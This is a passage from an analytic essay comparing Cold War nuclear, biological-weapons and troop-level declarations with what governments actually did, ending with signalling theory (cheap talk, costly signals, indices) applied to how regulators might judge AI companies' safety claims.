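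The planners also had better reasons. Selective strikes need a president who can still communicate with the forces, and Strategic Air Command's historians pointed out that the communications would probably not survive. In 1973 its commander doubted that the Soviets would regard a strike of more than a few missiles as limited. An outsider who knew of these objections would have had good grounds to expect delay, no matter how sincerely the president wanted the new options.

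### Was flexible response ever real?

*The Myth of Flexible Response* (Gavin, 2001) makes the best-known case that the United States did not put flexible response into practice. Gavin restated the case in *Must We Mean What We Say?*, published in War on the Rocks, writing that almost none of what McNamara said at Athens came to pass during McNamara's time in office. In Gavin's view, the war plan stayed almost completely unchanged under Kennedy and Johnson, and the United States cut its conventional forces for Europe. McNamara had also dismissed small nuclear forces like those of Britain and France, but the Kennedy administration offered to help improve them.

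Historians have mostly accepted this. In Hymans, Long and colleagues (2013), in *H-Diplo Roundtable Review*, four scholars discussed the book in which Gavin developed the argument. Austin Long summarised Gavin's explanation that Kennedy never committed himself to a serious conventional defence of Europe because keeping troops in Germany sent dollars abroad when Washington was worried about its balance of payments. Leopoldo Nuti thought the transition to flexible response was not complete until about a decade after NATO formally adopted it in 1967, "if it ever was". Joshua Rovner found the argument convincing. Philip Zelikow objected that Gavin concentrates on leaders, when the military services, laboratories and private firms did more to shape nuclear policy.

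"Myth" is probably too strong, though. Kennedy did send more troops in 1961. That autumn his officials also wrote a sequence of steps for a Berlin crisis, from small probes on the access roads through an embargo and conventional fighting to selective nuclear attacks. And five options, with the ability to spare particular countries, were a real change from SIOP-62, even if each option was huge. Flexible response was a fairly accurate guide to how Kennedy would have started a fight over Berlin, but a poor guide to the nuclear war plan. It also implied that American troop numbers in Europe would rise, but they fell after the first build-up.

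Another of McNamara's defences was his confidence that he and the president could have improvised a smaller attack in a crisis without relying on the SIOP options. Nobody can check this, because the crisis never came, but he would have had to use the same vulnerable communications that worried the planners.

### Assured destruction

By September 1963 McNamara was describing the purpose of nuclear forces differently. He told General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that deterrence required enough surviving strength to destroy the Soviet Union "as a viable society", which he defined as the loss of 30% of its population and 50% of its industry. He published similar figures in his annual statements to Congress: a quarter to a third of the population and two-thirds of industry in 1965, and a fifth to a quarter of the population and half of industry by 1968.

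In June 1964 the Joint Staff reviewed the guidance for the current war plan and reaffirmed that the first priority was to destroy the enemy's military capabilities, starting with nuclear forces. Attacking cities and industry was a "secondary concern", though a reader of the public statements would have assumed it was the main purpose of American missiles. Bomber bases came first on the list of urgent targets, followed by unprotected missile sites. Planners wanted a 95% chance of destroying the top-priority targets and 90% for most of the rest. Only one of the plan's five options included cities.

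McNamara's language had some influence on the planners. The Joint Staff considered using deaths, rather than damage to factories, as the main measure of success against cities. It calculated that killing 30% of all Chinese, or 212 million people, would take an "exorbitant" effort because most Chinese lived in the countryside, so it proposed a lower standard for China of 30 cities and 30% of the urban population. Taylor, too, thought the order of priorities needed further review. But military targets still came first in the early 1970s.

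The gap between doctrine and war plans arose largely because McNamara used assured destruction to decide how many weapons to buy, while his audience took it as a description of their targets. An attentive reader could have become suspicious from the size of the arsenal. In his 1968 statement, McNamara estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 30% of the Soviet population, but the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, most with a warhead of about that size, in addition to its submarines and bombers. Some of the excess was insurance against losing missiles in a Soviet first strike, so a reader could not have determined from these figures alone what the rest were for.

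### Retaliation and preemption

Under both massive retaliation and assured destruction, the United States would strike second, but from the start the SIOP included an option to strike first. Strategic Air Command's historians defined a preemptive attack as one launched after "unequivocal strategic warning" that the Soviet Union or China was about to attack the United States or its allies. Eisenhower had ruled out preventive war, which by contrast means attacking an enemy who isn't about to strike.

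Officials doubted early on that preemption would work. In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs estimated that it would severely damage only 42% of Soviet strategic attack forces. In September 1963 General Leon Johnson told Kennedy that the United States could not prevent unacceptable damage if nuclear war broke out. Preemption still stayed in the plan. The 1964 review lists two preemptive options and three retaliatory ones, and Burr counts three preemptive and two retaliatory by 1971. Schlesinger's 1974 guidance still allowed for preemption. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that Soviet generals did not know the details but consistently feared an American first strike.

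This gap lasted at least from 1961 into the mid-1970s. It is hard to call it a broken promise, because American officials emphasised retaliation without pledging never to strike first, and NATO's strategy openly relied on the threat of using nuclear weapons against a conventional invasion. Outsiders could have noticed the missing pledge, and also that the United States kept hundreds of missiles ready to launch at short notice, although that readiness also made sense as a way to avoid losing them on the ground.

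During the 1964 election campaign, President Lyndon Johnson denied a claim by his opponent, Barry Goldwater, that military commanders had advance authority to use nuclear weapons in some circumstances. In fact, Johnson had approved a new version of Eisenhower's standing instructions that March, giving commanders this authority if a Soviet attack left them unable to reach the president. In September his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, urged him to say something in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record. Bundy's summary of the instructions stayed secret until 1998, and outsiders in 1964 had only Goldwater's claim to weigh against Johnson's denial.

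The instructions were also much cruder than the SIOP. Until October 1968 they called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, whichever had attacked, even if the attack was conventional or accidental.

### The submarine order of 1941

None of these nuclear plans was tested in war, but an earlier American commitment was. In the 1930 London Naval Treaty, the United States accepted rules for submarine attacks on merchant ships, which a 1936 protocol restated so that other countries could join. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. The rules made no exception for war zones.

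Japan attacked Pearl Harbor early in the afternoon of 7 December 1941, Washington time. Before six that evening, Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, sent the order: "Execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare." Congress had not yet declared war. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet for most of the war, confirmed in written testimony for the Nuremberg trials that American submarines had fought this way from the first day.

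*Execute against Japan* (Holwitt, 2009) traces the decision to discussions among naval officers in the months before the attack, so anger alone does not explain its speed. For part of 1941, the government had a public legal commitment that its navy was preparing to ignore.

Outsiders could not have read those discussions, but they could have looked at how other signatories had behaved. Germany and Britain had also accepted the 1936 rules. Germany abandoned them within months of going to war in 1939, and in May 1940 Britain announced that it would sink all ships on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. The rules were also impractical, because a submarine has no room for a freighter's crew and is easy to sink while it waits on the surface. The United States had gone to war with Germany in 1917 largely over unrestricted submarine warfare, which would have been a respectable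 reason to expect it to keep its word. Still, a forecaster in November 1941 should probably have given more weight to what other signatories had done under the same pressure.

### What the doctrines did predict

The nuclear doctrines were best at predicting weapons purchases. Massive retaliation was a good guide to the 1950s budget, with its heavy spending on bombers. Assured destruction was an even better guide for a while, and roughly predicted the missile force that the United States built. In 1963 the Air Force wanted 250 to 750 more Minuteman missiles than the 1,000 that McNamara recommended. He argued that the extra missiles would not significantly improve the outcome of a war, and the force stopped at 1,000. He also supported 41 Polaris submarines with 16 missiles each, which could survive a Soviet attack and threaten cities afterwards.

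The reason is probably that McNamara had much more control over which missiles the government bought than over the target list in Omaha. The services needed his approval for their missile requests, but he could influence the target list only through written guidance that others carried out.

Even for purchases, the prediction held only for the number of missiles. In 1970 the United States began deploying missiles that could each send several warheads to separate targets. The number of Minuteman missiles stayed at 1,000, but that March Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official on the American arms control delegation, estimated that the Minuteman and submarine missiles would carry over 7,000 warheads by 1976.

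## Soviet statements that were wrongly believed and wrongly doubted

Soviet statements are harder to check than American ones, because Moscow has released far fewer of its papers. In the early 1990s John Hines, a former US Army officer and government analyst, repeatedly tried and failed to get useful Communist Party and Defence Ministry records from after 1960, so he interviewed the people who had made or served Soviet policy.

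### Hines's interviews

*Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) compares American assessments of Soviet nuclear strategy with what former Soviet officials told Hines. He did the work at BDM, a Pentagon contractor, for Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon's director of net assessment, and wrote a parallel version as a doctoral thesis. His interview record covers 22 people on the Soviet side, including General Staff officers, missile specialists, military analysts and aides to Party leaders. They included Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who had headed the General Staff, and General Andrian Danilevich, who had directed the writing of its main work on strategy. Hines also interviewed seven Americans, including Marshall and two former defence secretaries.

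He chose people from rival organisations, interviewed them separately, and asked them all the same questions where he could. Some needed several meetings over three or four years before they would say anything useful. He then compared their answers with a restricted Soviet military journal and with lectures that an Afghan colonel had copied down at the General Staff's academy in the 1970s.

These checks help, but retired officers of a defeated power had reasons to remember themselves as peaceful. They could also blame much on Andrei Grechko, who became defence minister in 1967 and died in 1976. Hines was not neutral either, because he had spent part of the 1980s arguing with other American analysts about Soviet intentions and had lost most of those arguments.

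Hines found that most American observers had understood the basic doctrine. They knew that Soviet leaders doubted they could survive a nuclear war, would try to keep a European war conventional for as long as possible, and wanted nuclear superiority. When observers were wrong, they usually overstated Soviet aggressiveness. A small group of analysts, influential from about 1975 to 1985, believed that the Soviet Union was ready to start a nuclear war and expected to win it. A few people made the opposite mistake and thought that Moscow had accepted parity. Cabinet-level officials did better than the specialists, and Hines thinks this was because they looked at the data themselves and ignored much of the analysis.

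Almost everyone overlooked the power of the Soviet arms industry. In July 1969 the country's Defence Council had to choose between two new intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), the SS-17 and the SS-19, and decided to build both. At times the Soviet Union was developing 12 kinds of ICBM at once. Much of this output served to keep factories busy, but American analysts assumed that the armed forces had asked for the weapons and looked for a strategy that would require them. When Dmitry Ustinov, who had spent his career running arms production, became defence minister in 1976, one general recalled that officers felt they "had been taken over by the enemy".

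Marshall wrote in a September 1995 memo that he was not entirely satisfied with the report and that Hines had left the company before finishing it, according to a summary by Burr and Savranskaya, who published the BDM version in 2009. They conclude that the argument about the arms industry had not persuaded him. He had some reason to doubt it, since General Staff officers could be expected to blame the factories for an arsenal that had strained the economy. But the industrialists Hines met agreed that the officers had usually lost these disputes. Industry and strategy probably both enlarged the arsenal, since Grechko also wanted as many missiles as possible for military reasons.

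### Pipes and the belief in victory

Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, made the best-known case for the view that Hines rejects. In 1976 he led Team B, a panel of outsiders to whom the director of the CIA gave secret material so they could write a rival estimate of Soviet aims. The panel acknowledged in its report that its members were known for taking "a more somber view" of the threat than the CIA's analysts.

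In July 1977 Pipes published "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War" in *Commentary*, relying heavily on Soviet military writings. He argued that the Soviets believed the better-prepared country "could win and emerge a viable society". Americans thought of nuclear war as mutual suicide and assumed that the Soviets did too. That October, The Harvard Crimson's *U.S. Defense* (1977) reported his prediction that the Soviets would be ahead in almost all aspects of nuclear arms by 1981 or 1982.

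Pipes seems to have read the military writings correctly. A secret 1964 study by General Petr Ivashutin, the head of Soviet military intelligence, assumed that the Soviet Union could prevail because the West was more vulnerable to nuclear devastation, according to the Wilson Center's *Secret Plan for Nuclear War in Europe*. Grechko wanted to be able to destroy American missiles before launch and resisted spending money on protecting Soviet ones. Danilevich told Hines that until the early 1980s people accepted that survival was possible. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still credits Team B with showing the CIA that it had been interpreting Soviet programmes without considering Soviet culture and politics.

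But the leaders don't seem to have believed what the generals wrote. In June 1968 the head of the main missile research institute told a Defence Ministry council, with Grechko in the room, that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. At an exercise in 1972, the staff told the leadership that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85% of industry. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, then had to press a button as part of the exercise. A general who was present remembered him trembling and asking Grechko, "this is definitely an exercise?"

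Nobody circulated the results of the 1972 study. Later models assumed that some warheads would fail or miss, which made the results more acceptable. Vitalii Tsygichko, who built such models for the General Staff, told Hines that the state needed an official belief in victory for ideological reasons. Brezhnev was therefore probably sincere when he said publicly that nuclear war would be "madness", and Pipes was wrong to think the military literature was better evidence of what Brezhnev believed.

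The published literature was misleading even as a guide to military thinking. In 1966 the Soviet army produced two textbooks on tactics with the same editor and nearly the same title. The public one was mostly about nuclear war, while the secret one dealt entirely with conventional fighting under the threat of nuclear attack. An outsider who read only the public one would have thought the army more committed to using nuclear weapons than it was.

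### Why the analysts erred

Hines attributes the errors mainly to bad habits in handling evidence. Many analysts wrongly assumed that the Soviet leadership had a single view on every important question. The 1969 meeting that approved both missiles also adopted a strategy of retaliating rather than striking first, but Grechko signed the decision and then spent years delaying the stronger silos and mobile missiles it required. There was evidence of both policies, and analysts tended to accept what fitted their expectations and dismiss the rest as propaganda. Some also used quotations from the 1950s and 1960s to describe Soviet doctrine in the early 1980s.

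He also thinks that Americans were partly arguing about their own strategy. Officials who wanted the United States to prepare to fight and survive a nuclear war found it awkward to say so in public, so they said that the Soviets were already doing it. One senior strategist admitted to him that this had influenced his own enthusiasm for describing the Soviets as "war-fighters". Russian military writing had no such term. Some American linguists had translated *voina*, the ordinary word for war, as "war-fighting". Soviet translators, in turn, rendered American "deterrence" with a word that means frightening someone, but used a word that means restraint for Soviet deterrence.

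A related mistake was to compare the writings of Soviet generals with those of American political scientists. The Soviet generals wrote about how to fight a war. The best-known American texts were by civilians and dealt with how to prevent one, while the officers who planned American nuclear strikes published very little. The comparison therefore made a difference in who was writing look like a difference between the two countries.

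This explanation is less certain than the findings about Soviet policy. Hines acknowledges that interviews in Moscow can't reveal why people in Washington made mistakes, so he relies partly on his own experience. Some of it was bitter, as when intelligence managers took a briefing he had given NATO commanders over several hours and cut it to twelve minutes for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But anyone with the old reports can check them for outdated quotations.

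The misreading may have had consequences. A Team B member told WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, that a panel under President Carter's national security adviser later reached similar conclusions, and that these became the basis for Carter's 1980 directive on nuclear targeting. Soviet officials told Hines that they saw the directive as a plan for a surprise attack on their leadership.

### The no-first-use pledge of 1982

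In 1982, Brezhnev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union "assumes an obligation not to be the first to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions*. After the Cold War, historians found plans in the archives of Moscow's former allies that seemed to contradict the pledge.

Luňák's *Planning for Nuclear War* presents a 1964 Czechoslovak war plan that Moscow had approved. The plan assumed that the West would open the war with a massive nuclear strike. Czechoslovak troops were to be ready to advance into West Germany immediately after their own side's nuclear strike, cross the Rhine, and reach eastern France by the seventh or eighth day. Their next objective was Lyon.

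Some historians read such documents as evidence of a first-use strategy. The National Security Archive's *Soviets Planned Nuclear First Strike to Preempt West, Documents Show* (2005), which announced a collection edited by Vojtech Mastny and Malcolm Byrne, describes a long-standing strategy for attacking Western Europe that included using nuclear weapons first. It cites documents about a 1977 exercise and a 1978 meeting of the chiefs of staff. The German Defence Ministry came to a similar conclusion from East German records. It reported that in many exercises of the late 1970s and early 1980s, Warsaw Pact forces used nuclear weapons either in a surprise first strike or in a counterstrike.

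Hines's sources say these plans describe preemption of an expected NATO strike. General Makhmut Gareev, who had run training at the General Staff, said the rules forbade Soviet forces to practise starting a nuclear war. Hines also cites the historian Beatrice Heuser, who examined the same East German records and found that NATO was always the first to prepare for nuclear use. Luňák cites accounts from the 1960s according to which the Warsaw Pact was to launch a massive preemptive strike only if three sources had confirmed that the enemy was about to use nuclear weapons.

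The two readings differ less than they seem to. Even the 2005 announcement says the aim was "apparently" to preempt NATO. Much of the disagreement is about which of these cases counts as first use.

| When Soviet forces fire | Usual name | Consistent with Brezhnev's words? |
|---|---|---|
| NATO is not preparing a nuclear strike | First strike | No |
| NATO seems about to launch | Preemption | No |
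| NATO missiles are in the air | Launch under attack | Probably |
| NATO warheads have exploded | Retaliation | Yes |

Hines's sources counted only the first case as first use. But a country that fires because it expects an attack still fires first, and Brezhnev made no exception for that. Even under the sources' narrower definition, the plans would have conflicted with his pledge if they were still in force when he made it.

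People who doubted the Soviet pledge not to use nuclear weapons first may have been wrong. The Czechoslovak plan and the documents about the 1977 exercise and the 1978 meeting all predate the pledge. Danilevich said that the Soviet Union had renounced preemption by 1980. Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, disagreed and told Hines that the General Staff had continued to plan for launching on early warning. Hines thinks the political leadership gave up preemption around 1981 but the military never completely did.

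American intelligence did not rely on the Soviet pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. In *Warsaw Pact Military Perceptions of NATO Nuclear Initiation* (1986), the CIA expected Soviet leaders to approve first use only to preempt large-scale nuclear use by NATO or, in what Warsaw Pact theorists thought a remote possibility, to avoid general defeat. The CIA also judged that the Soviets were not confident they could detect NATO's preparations and would have to rely heavily on predicting when NATO would act.

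This leaves very little difference between preemption and first use. Soviet planners thought NATO was almost certain to use nuclear weapons if Soviet troops tried to cross the Rhine. A Soviet commander at the Rhine might therefore have urged a nuclear strike based on that prediction, even if NATO had not decided to use nuclear weapons. The American war plan also had a preemptive option, but the United States had not pledged to avoid first use.

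The Soviet Union's 1982 pledge not to use nuclear weapons first is an untested commitment. It would have mattered only in a war with another nuclear power, and no such war came. The Soviet Union never used nuclear weapons after 1982, but this doesn't show that the pledge restrained it, because the United States, which had made no such pledge, didn't use them either. Russia dropped the pledge in its 1993 military doctrine, so from then on the right code is "revised before the test".

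The Soviet no-first-use pledge was a fairly good guide to how the Soviets wanted a war to begin. They expected to win in Europe with conventional forces and had little reason to use nuclear weapons first. The pledge was a much poorer guide to what they would have done a week into the war, with NATO close to defeat.

It is even less certain whether an earlier declaration was true. Soviet officials had long said that any nuclear attack on their country would bring a full-scale response, but from 1978 the General Staff privately discussed smaller responses. Hines asked Vitalii Kataev, a Party official who had worked closely with the top leaders for years, what they would have done if three American missiles had hit remote military targets. After a long pause, Kataev answered, "I just don't know." The leaders may not have known either, in which case no archive will contain the answer.

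### A false statement that lasted

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 unconditionally banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositary governments. In 1975, the year the treaty came into force, Soviet diplomats declared that their country had no such weapons.

By then the Soviet government was expanding its biological weapons programme. It had recently set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that did legitimate pharmaceutical work and also developed weapons from diseases such as plague, anthrax and smallpox. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

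The Soviet biological weapons program was hard to detect because the same laboratories and fermenters can make vaccines or weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention allowed research for protective purposes and gave nobody a right to inspect. The best clue came in April 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but the Soviet government blamed infected meat. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented that account in the United States, and several American scientists found it plausible. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, later led the team that disproved it by showing, in 1994, that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of a military facility on a single day.

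Testimony from insiders finally exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Biopreparat's former deputy head, Ken Alibek, reached the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had continued in violation of the treaty.

The correct code for the Soviet promise is "broken" from the day the treaty took effect. Until 1989, however, a careful outsider would probably have had to write "impossible to tell from outside", with a note about Sverdlovsk. The absence of proof should not have counted in Moscow's favour, because it would have been evidence of compliance only if a violation would probably have been visible, and a hidden biological weapons programme would not have been.

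### Nixon's renunciation as Moscow saw it

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before there was a treaty, and soon extended the ban to toxins. The United States then destroyed its stocks and turned part of its main research centre, Fort Detrick in Maryland, over to cancer research. The statement was true, with one small exception. In 1975 a Senate committee learned that someone at the CIA had kept a few grams of shellfish toxin against the president's orders.

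People in the Soviet biological weapons programme did not believe President Nixon when he renounced such weapons in 1969. Ken Alibek recalled in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that they thought the Americans were just hiding their work more carefully, even though the United States was destroying weapons and laying off researchers. Alibek joined Biopreparat in 1975, so his account of the first reaction is second-hand, and a defector's memoir calls for some caution. But the disbelief makes sense, because the Soviet officials best placed to judge the American claim were secretly making weapons themselves and assumed their rivals would do the same.

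American counterintelligence may have made this worse. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst and diplomat, wrote in 2000 that double agents had fed Moscow false reports of a secret American biological programme around the time of the renunciation. If he is right, Soviet analysts had false secret intelligence that contradicted a true public statement, and they would naturally have trusted the intelligence.

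Alibek came to believe the American renunciation in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and found them disused or used for other work. A similar visit twenty years earlier might have made the renunciation easier to believe, but neither government was offering one.

### Khrushchev's troop figure

In January 1960 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that he would cut the armed forces by a third, from 3,624,000 men. The current American intelligence estimate was 4,325,000, about 700,000 men or 19% higher. Anyone comparing the two figures could easily have concluded that Khrushchev was hiding the difference.

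Some people at the CIA thought he might be right, and the agency's director, Allen Dulles, ordered a new estimate. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, each American service counted the men in its Soviet counterpart, and at first the combined total came out even higher than before. The CIA then asked the services to justify their figures in detail, and often they could not. The Air Force had concentrated on counting aircraft and the Navy on ships, so neither knew much about personnel. The Army had a good list of Soviet divisions but little evidence of how full most of them were. It had assumed they averaged about 70% of full strength, but the real level was roughly half that.

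In May 1960 the new estimate concluded that Khrushchev's figure was "substantially correct", and all the services agreed. The old number had been unreliable for years. American estimates stayed between 4 and 4.5 million in the early and middle 1950s, while Soviet forces grew from under 4 million men in 1948 to nearly 6 million in 1952–53 and then shrank to around 4 million. People doubted Khrushchev's statement only because they compared it with a figure that nobody had examined closely.

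The figure described the present, and its accuracy was weak evidence that Khrushchev would keep the promise that came with it. He suspended the promised troop cut in July 1961, during the Berlin crisis.

### Guessing from capability

Analysts who distrust statements often assume that the other side will build what it can. American intelligence did this with Soviet missiles after the Soviet Union tested its first ICBM and launched Sputnik in 1957. A December 1957 estimate predicted that the Soviet Union would have 100 ICBMs by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961, but it had four in 1961.

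Khrushchev encouraged Americans to overestimate his missile force by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, but his boasts were not the main cause of the mistake. Garthoff blames a lack of information and a habit of assuming the worst because it seemed prudent. When the Soviets stopped testing ICBMs for a long period in 1958–59, the CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the missile had technical problems, while the Air Force thought it worked so well that the Soviets had moved on to deploying it. In fact, Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better model, and in 1961 satellite photographs showed how few missiles they had.

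American intelligence overestimated some Soviet forces and underestimated others. In 1960 it expected the Soviets to stop at 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not the United States. They built 709. It had also predicted 700 to 800 long-range bombers, but the Soviets never had more than 150, while their medium-range bombers reached more than twice the forecast number. Garthoff's explanation is that American planners cared most about weapons that could cross an ocean and assumed that the Soviets did too. But the Soviets had American nuclear bases close to their borders and gave a high priority to destroying them.

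Soviet analysts made the same kind of mistake about American missiles. From 1964 to 1966 the General Staff set off large explosive charges near test silos and found that a nuclear explosion on the ground could disable a missile up to a kilometre away. One shock wave could push a silo three metres out of the earth. Soviet satellite photographs then showed that American silos had thin covers and stood fairly close together. The General Staff assumed that American scientists had run similar tests and must know how vulnerable the silos were. It concluded that the missiles were meant for a first strike, because they wouldn't survive a Soviet attack.

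The Americans judged the danger to silos by a different standard. They planned to attack silos with explosions in the air, because they wanted damage that satellites could confirm afterwards, and they assumed the Soviets would do the same. So they underestimated how worried the Soviets were about their own silos. When Soviet engineers cut the time needed to launch a missile from around half an hour to about a minute, most American observers took it as preparation for a preemptive strike. According to Hines, the main purpose was to get the missiles out of their silos before American warheads arrived.

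## Judging what a statement cost and whom it was for

Khrushchev told the truth about the size of his army and exaggerated wildly about his missiles, and he gave up nothing by making either statement. Economists call such statements cheap talk. A listener can still learn from cheap talk if the speaker has some reason not to lie. Trager gives an example in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), in which a job applicant claims long flying experience to get the better paid of two jobs. An employer who can't check the claim would normally have little reason to believe it. But if the better-paid job is flying the plane and the other is serving the passengers, an applicant who lies might crash, so the claim deserves some weight.

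### Why believable messages are vague

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) shows how much a listener can learn from cheap talk. In their model, the speaker knows a number that the listener doesn't and sends a message about it. The listener then takes an action that affects them both. If the two want different actions, the speaker can credibly indicate only the range the number falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the proof, but the theorem still holds.

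Suppose an AI company knows how dangerous its new model is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. A regulator chooses how strict the safeguards should be on the same scale. The regulator wants strictness to equal danger, while the company wants it 10 points lower. If the regulator believed the company's exact figures, a company with a model at 60 would report 50 and get the safeguards it wanted. The regulator would learn to add 10, the company would start subtracting 20, and soon the regulator could no longer use the figures to judge the danger.

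The company can still be honest if it uses two vaguer messages, "below 70" and "above 70", and the regulator sets safeguards at the middle of the stated range, which is 35 or 85. A company whose model is at exactly 70 wants safeguards of 60, so it has no preference between the two, which are both 25 points away. With a safer model it prefers 35 and with a more dangerous one it prefers 85, so it has no reason to lie. A dividing line at 50 would not work. The regulator would set safeguards at 25 or 75, and a company with a model at 55, which wants 45, would do better by falsely saying "below 50".

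The same calculation for other gaps gives these results.

| Gap between what the company and the regulator want | Most messages the regulator can believe | Range covered by the most reassuring message |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 5 | 0–36 |
| 5 points | 3 | 0–53 |
| 10 points | 2 | 0–70 |
| 25 points or more | 1 | 0–100 |

The regulator learns nothing if only one message is ever sent. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), a speaker and listener who want exactly the same thing can share everything, but cheap talk is useless if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

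The most reassuring message covers the widest range of actual risk levels because the company is tempted to reassure. A regulator therefore learns more from a company that admits its model is dangerous than from one that says its model is safe. The reverse is true if the company gains by exaggerating the danger, for example to impress investors with the model's capabilities. The example also assumes that the regulator knows how far its interests differ from the company's, which outsiders usually have to guess.

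### Paying now or paying later

A speaker who wants more credibility than cheap talk allows can send a costly signal, an act or statement that someone who didn't mean it would be unwilling to make. Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. Leaders can sink costs by spending money upfront, for example on mobilising troops, that they can't recover whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands by making a public threat, so that voters will punish them if they back down. Tying hands carries no penalty if the leader follows through.

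An AI company sinks costs when it builds secure facilities before it has a model that needs them. It ties its hands when it signs a contract that requires it to pay customers if it breaks a promise.

Spending is informative only if an insincere company wouldn't do it. Suppose that being trusted is worth $50 million to a company that doesn't intend to follow its safety policy. It would spend $10 million on a safety team to look sincere, so an outsider learns little from a team of that size. It wouldn't spend $100 million unless the money also bought something else it wanted, such as better security, which protects trade secrets as well as the public.

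A promise can be expensive to keep without being expensive to make. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of a fifth of its compute sounded serious because keeping it would have been very expensive. But OpenAI spent almost nothing to announce it and risked only embarrassment by breaking it, so the pledge was much closer to cheap talk than to a costly signal.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, because only those who mean to follow through will accept a loss up front or risk a penalty for backing down. Sincere leaders should also make their threats as explicit as possible, since they don't expect to back down. Trager (2016) points out in *The Diplomacy of War and Peace* that real leaders often hedge, and it is unclear how to fit this into the theory. He cites experiments in which the public punished leaders more for abandoning specific threats than vague ones, but also a good deal of research casting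 doubt on whether such penalties matter much in real crises. A vaguely worded AI policy is therefore only weak evidence of bad faith, though it does leave the company with less to lose if it changes course.

Robert Jervis drew a related distinction in his 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations*. Signals are statements or gestures that a dishonest actor can make as easily as an honest one. Indices are evidence that would take too much money or effort to fake, or that is too inherent to the actor, according to the profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*. A country's population and resources are indices. For an AI developer, indices would include its chip purchases and electricity contracts.

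Indices still need interpretation. The Soviet Union cut the time it needed to launch a missile, at great expense, but most American observers misread the reason. Some indices also become easier to fake once the speaker knows people are watching them. If outsiders start counting a company's safety researchers, the company can give more of its engineers that job title.

### What private talk can reveal

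Diplomats have long acted as if costly signals aren't the only ones that count, and as if they can learn from what rival governments tell them in private, where no voters are listening. In the autumn of 1876 Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied, very delicately and in private, that it couldn't guarantee its neutrality. Trager writes that from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria, and a Russian diplomat recalled that his government had dropped the idea of declaring war because of the warning.

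Trager argues that the warning was risky for Germany because Russia, if it believed the warning, might have armed or looked for allies against Germany. A German government that cared little about Austria would not have taken that risk. Game theorists still classify such a message as costless, because the possible harm comes from the listener's reaction and not from sending the message.

Reputation is another reason to be honest in private. Anne Sartori argued in *The Might of the Pen* (2002) that a state that is caught bluffing becomes less able to communicate and less likely to get what it wants in the near future, so it has reason to save its credibility for disputes that matter. Guisinger and Smith (2002) add that a reputation for honesty may belong to the country or to an individual leader. The same uncertainty arises with AI companies, where the executive who gave an assurance may have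 left by the time it matters.

Trager tested how much diplomats relied on talk by using the Confidential Print, the documents that the British Foreign Office circulated to the cabinet, its own officials and the monarch. He went through the papers from 1855 to July 1914 and recorded each conclusion that British officials drew about the security plans or behaviour of Austria-Hungary, France, Germany and Russia. *The Inference Dataset* (2017), an appendix to his book on diplomacy, explains how he counted these conclusions. He made two entries for a conclusion with two stated causes, and one entry for an identical conclusion drawn several times, with a note of the repeats.

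About half of the conclusions came from diplomatic encounters. Far fewer came from military evidence such as weapons programmes or the balance of power.

Sartori herself raised some doubts about these figures in *Roundtable XI-16* (Maddux, Hall and colleagues, 2020), a set of reviews of Trager's book. Diplomats write to persuade their superiors and to look good, and they may not know why they reached a conclusion. Foreign ministry staff are also likely to write about what they heard through diplomatic channels, so army papers might have produced a very different share. The study is good evidence that experienced officials took private talk seriously, but it doesn't establish that they were right to do so.

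The political scientist Marcus Holmes pointed out in the same reviews that most of Trager's cases concern intentions over the following days, weeks or months. Many AI policies describe what a company will do years from now with models that don't exist yet. Even an honest private assurance would be much less useful over that period, because the company's intentions could change.

### What leaders and intelligence services looked at

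A signal can do its sender serious political damage and still fail to persuade. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, visited Israel in 1977. His foreign minister resigned and the Arab League expelled Egypt, but Israeli defence officials worried that the visit was a trick, as Holmes also recounts.

Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) examines which evidence leaders and intelligence services used to judge an adversary's long-term intentions. Its three cases are British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and drew on interviews with former officials.

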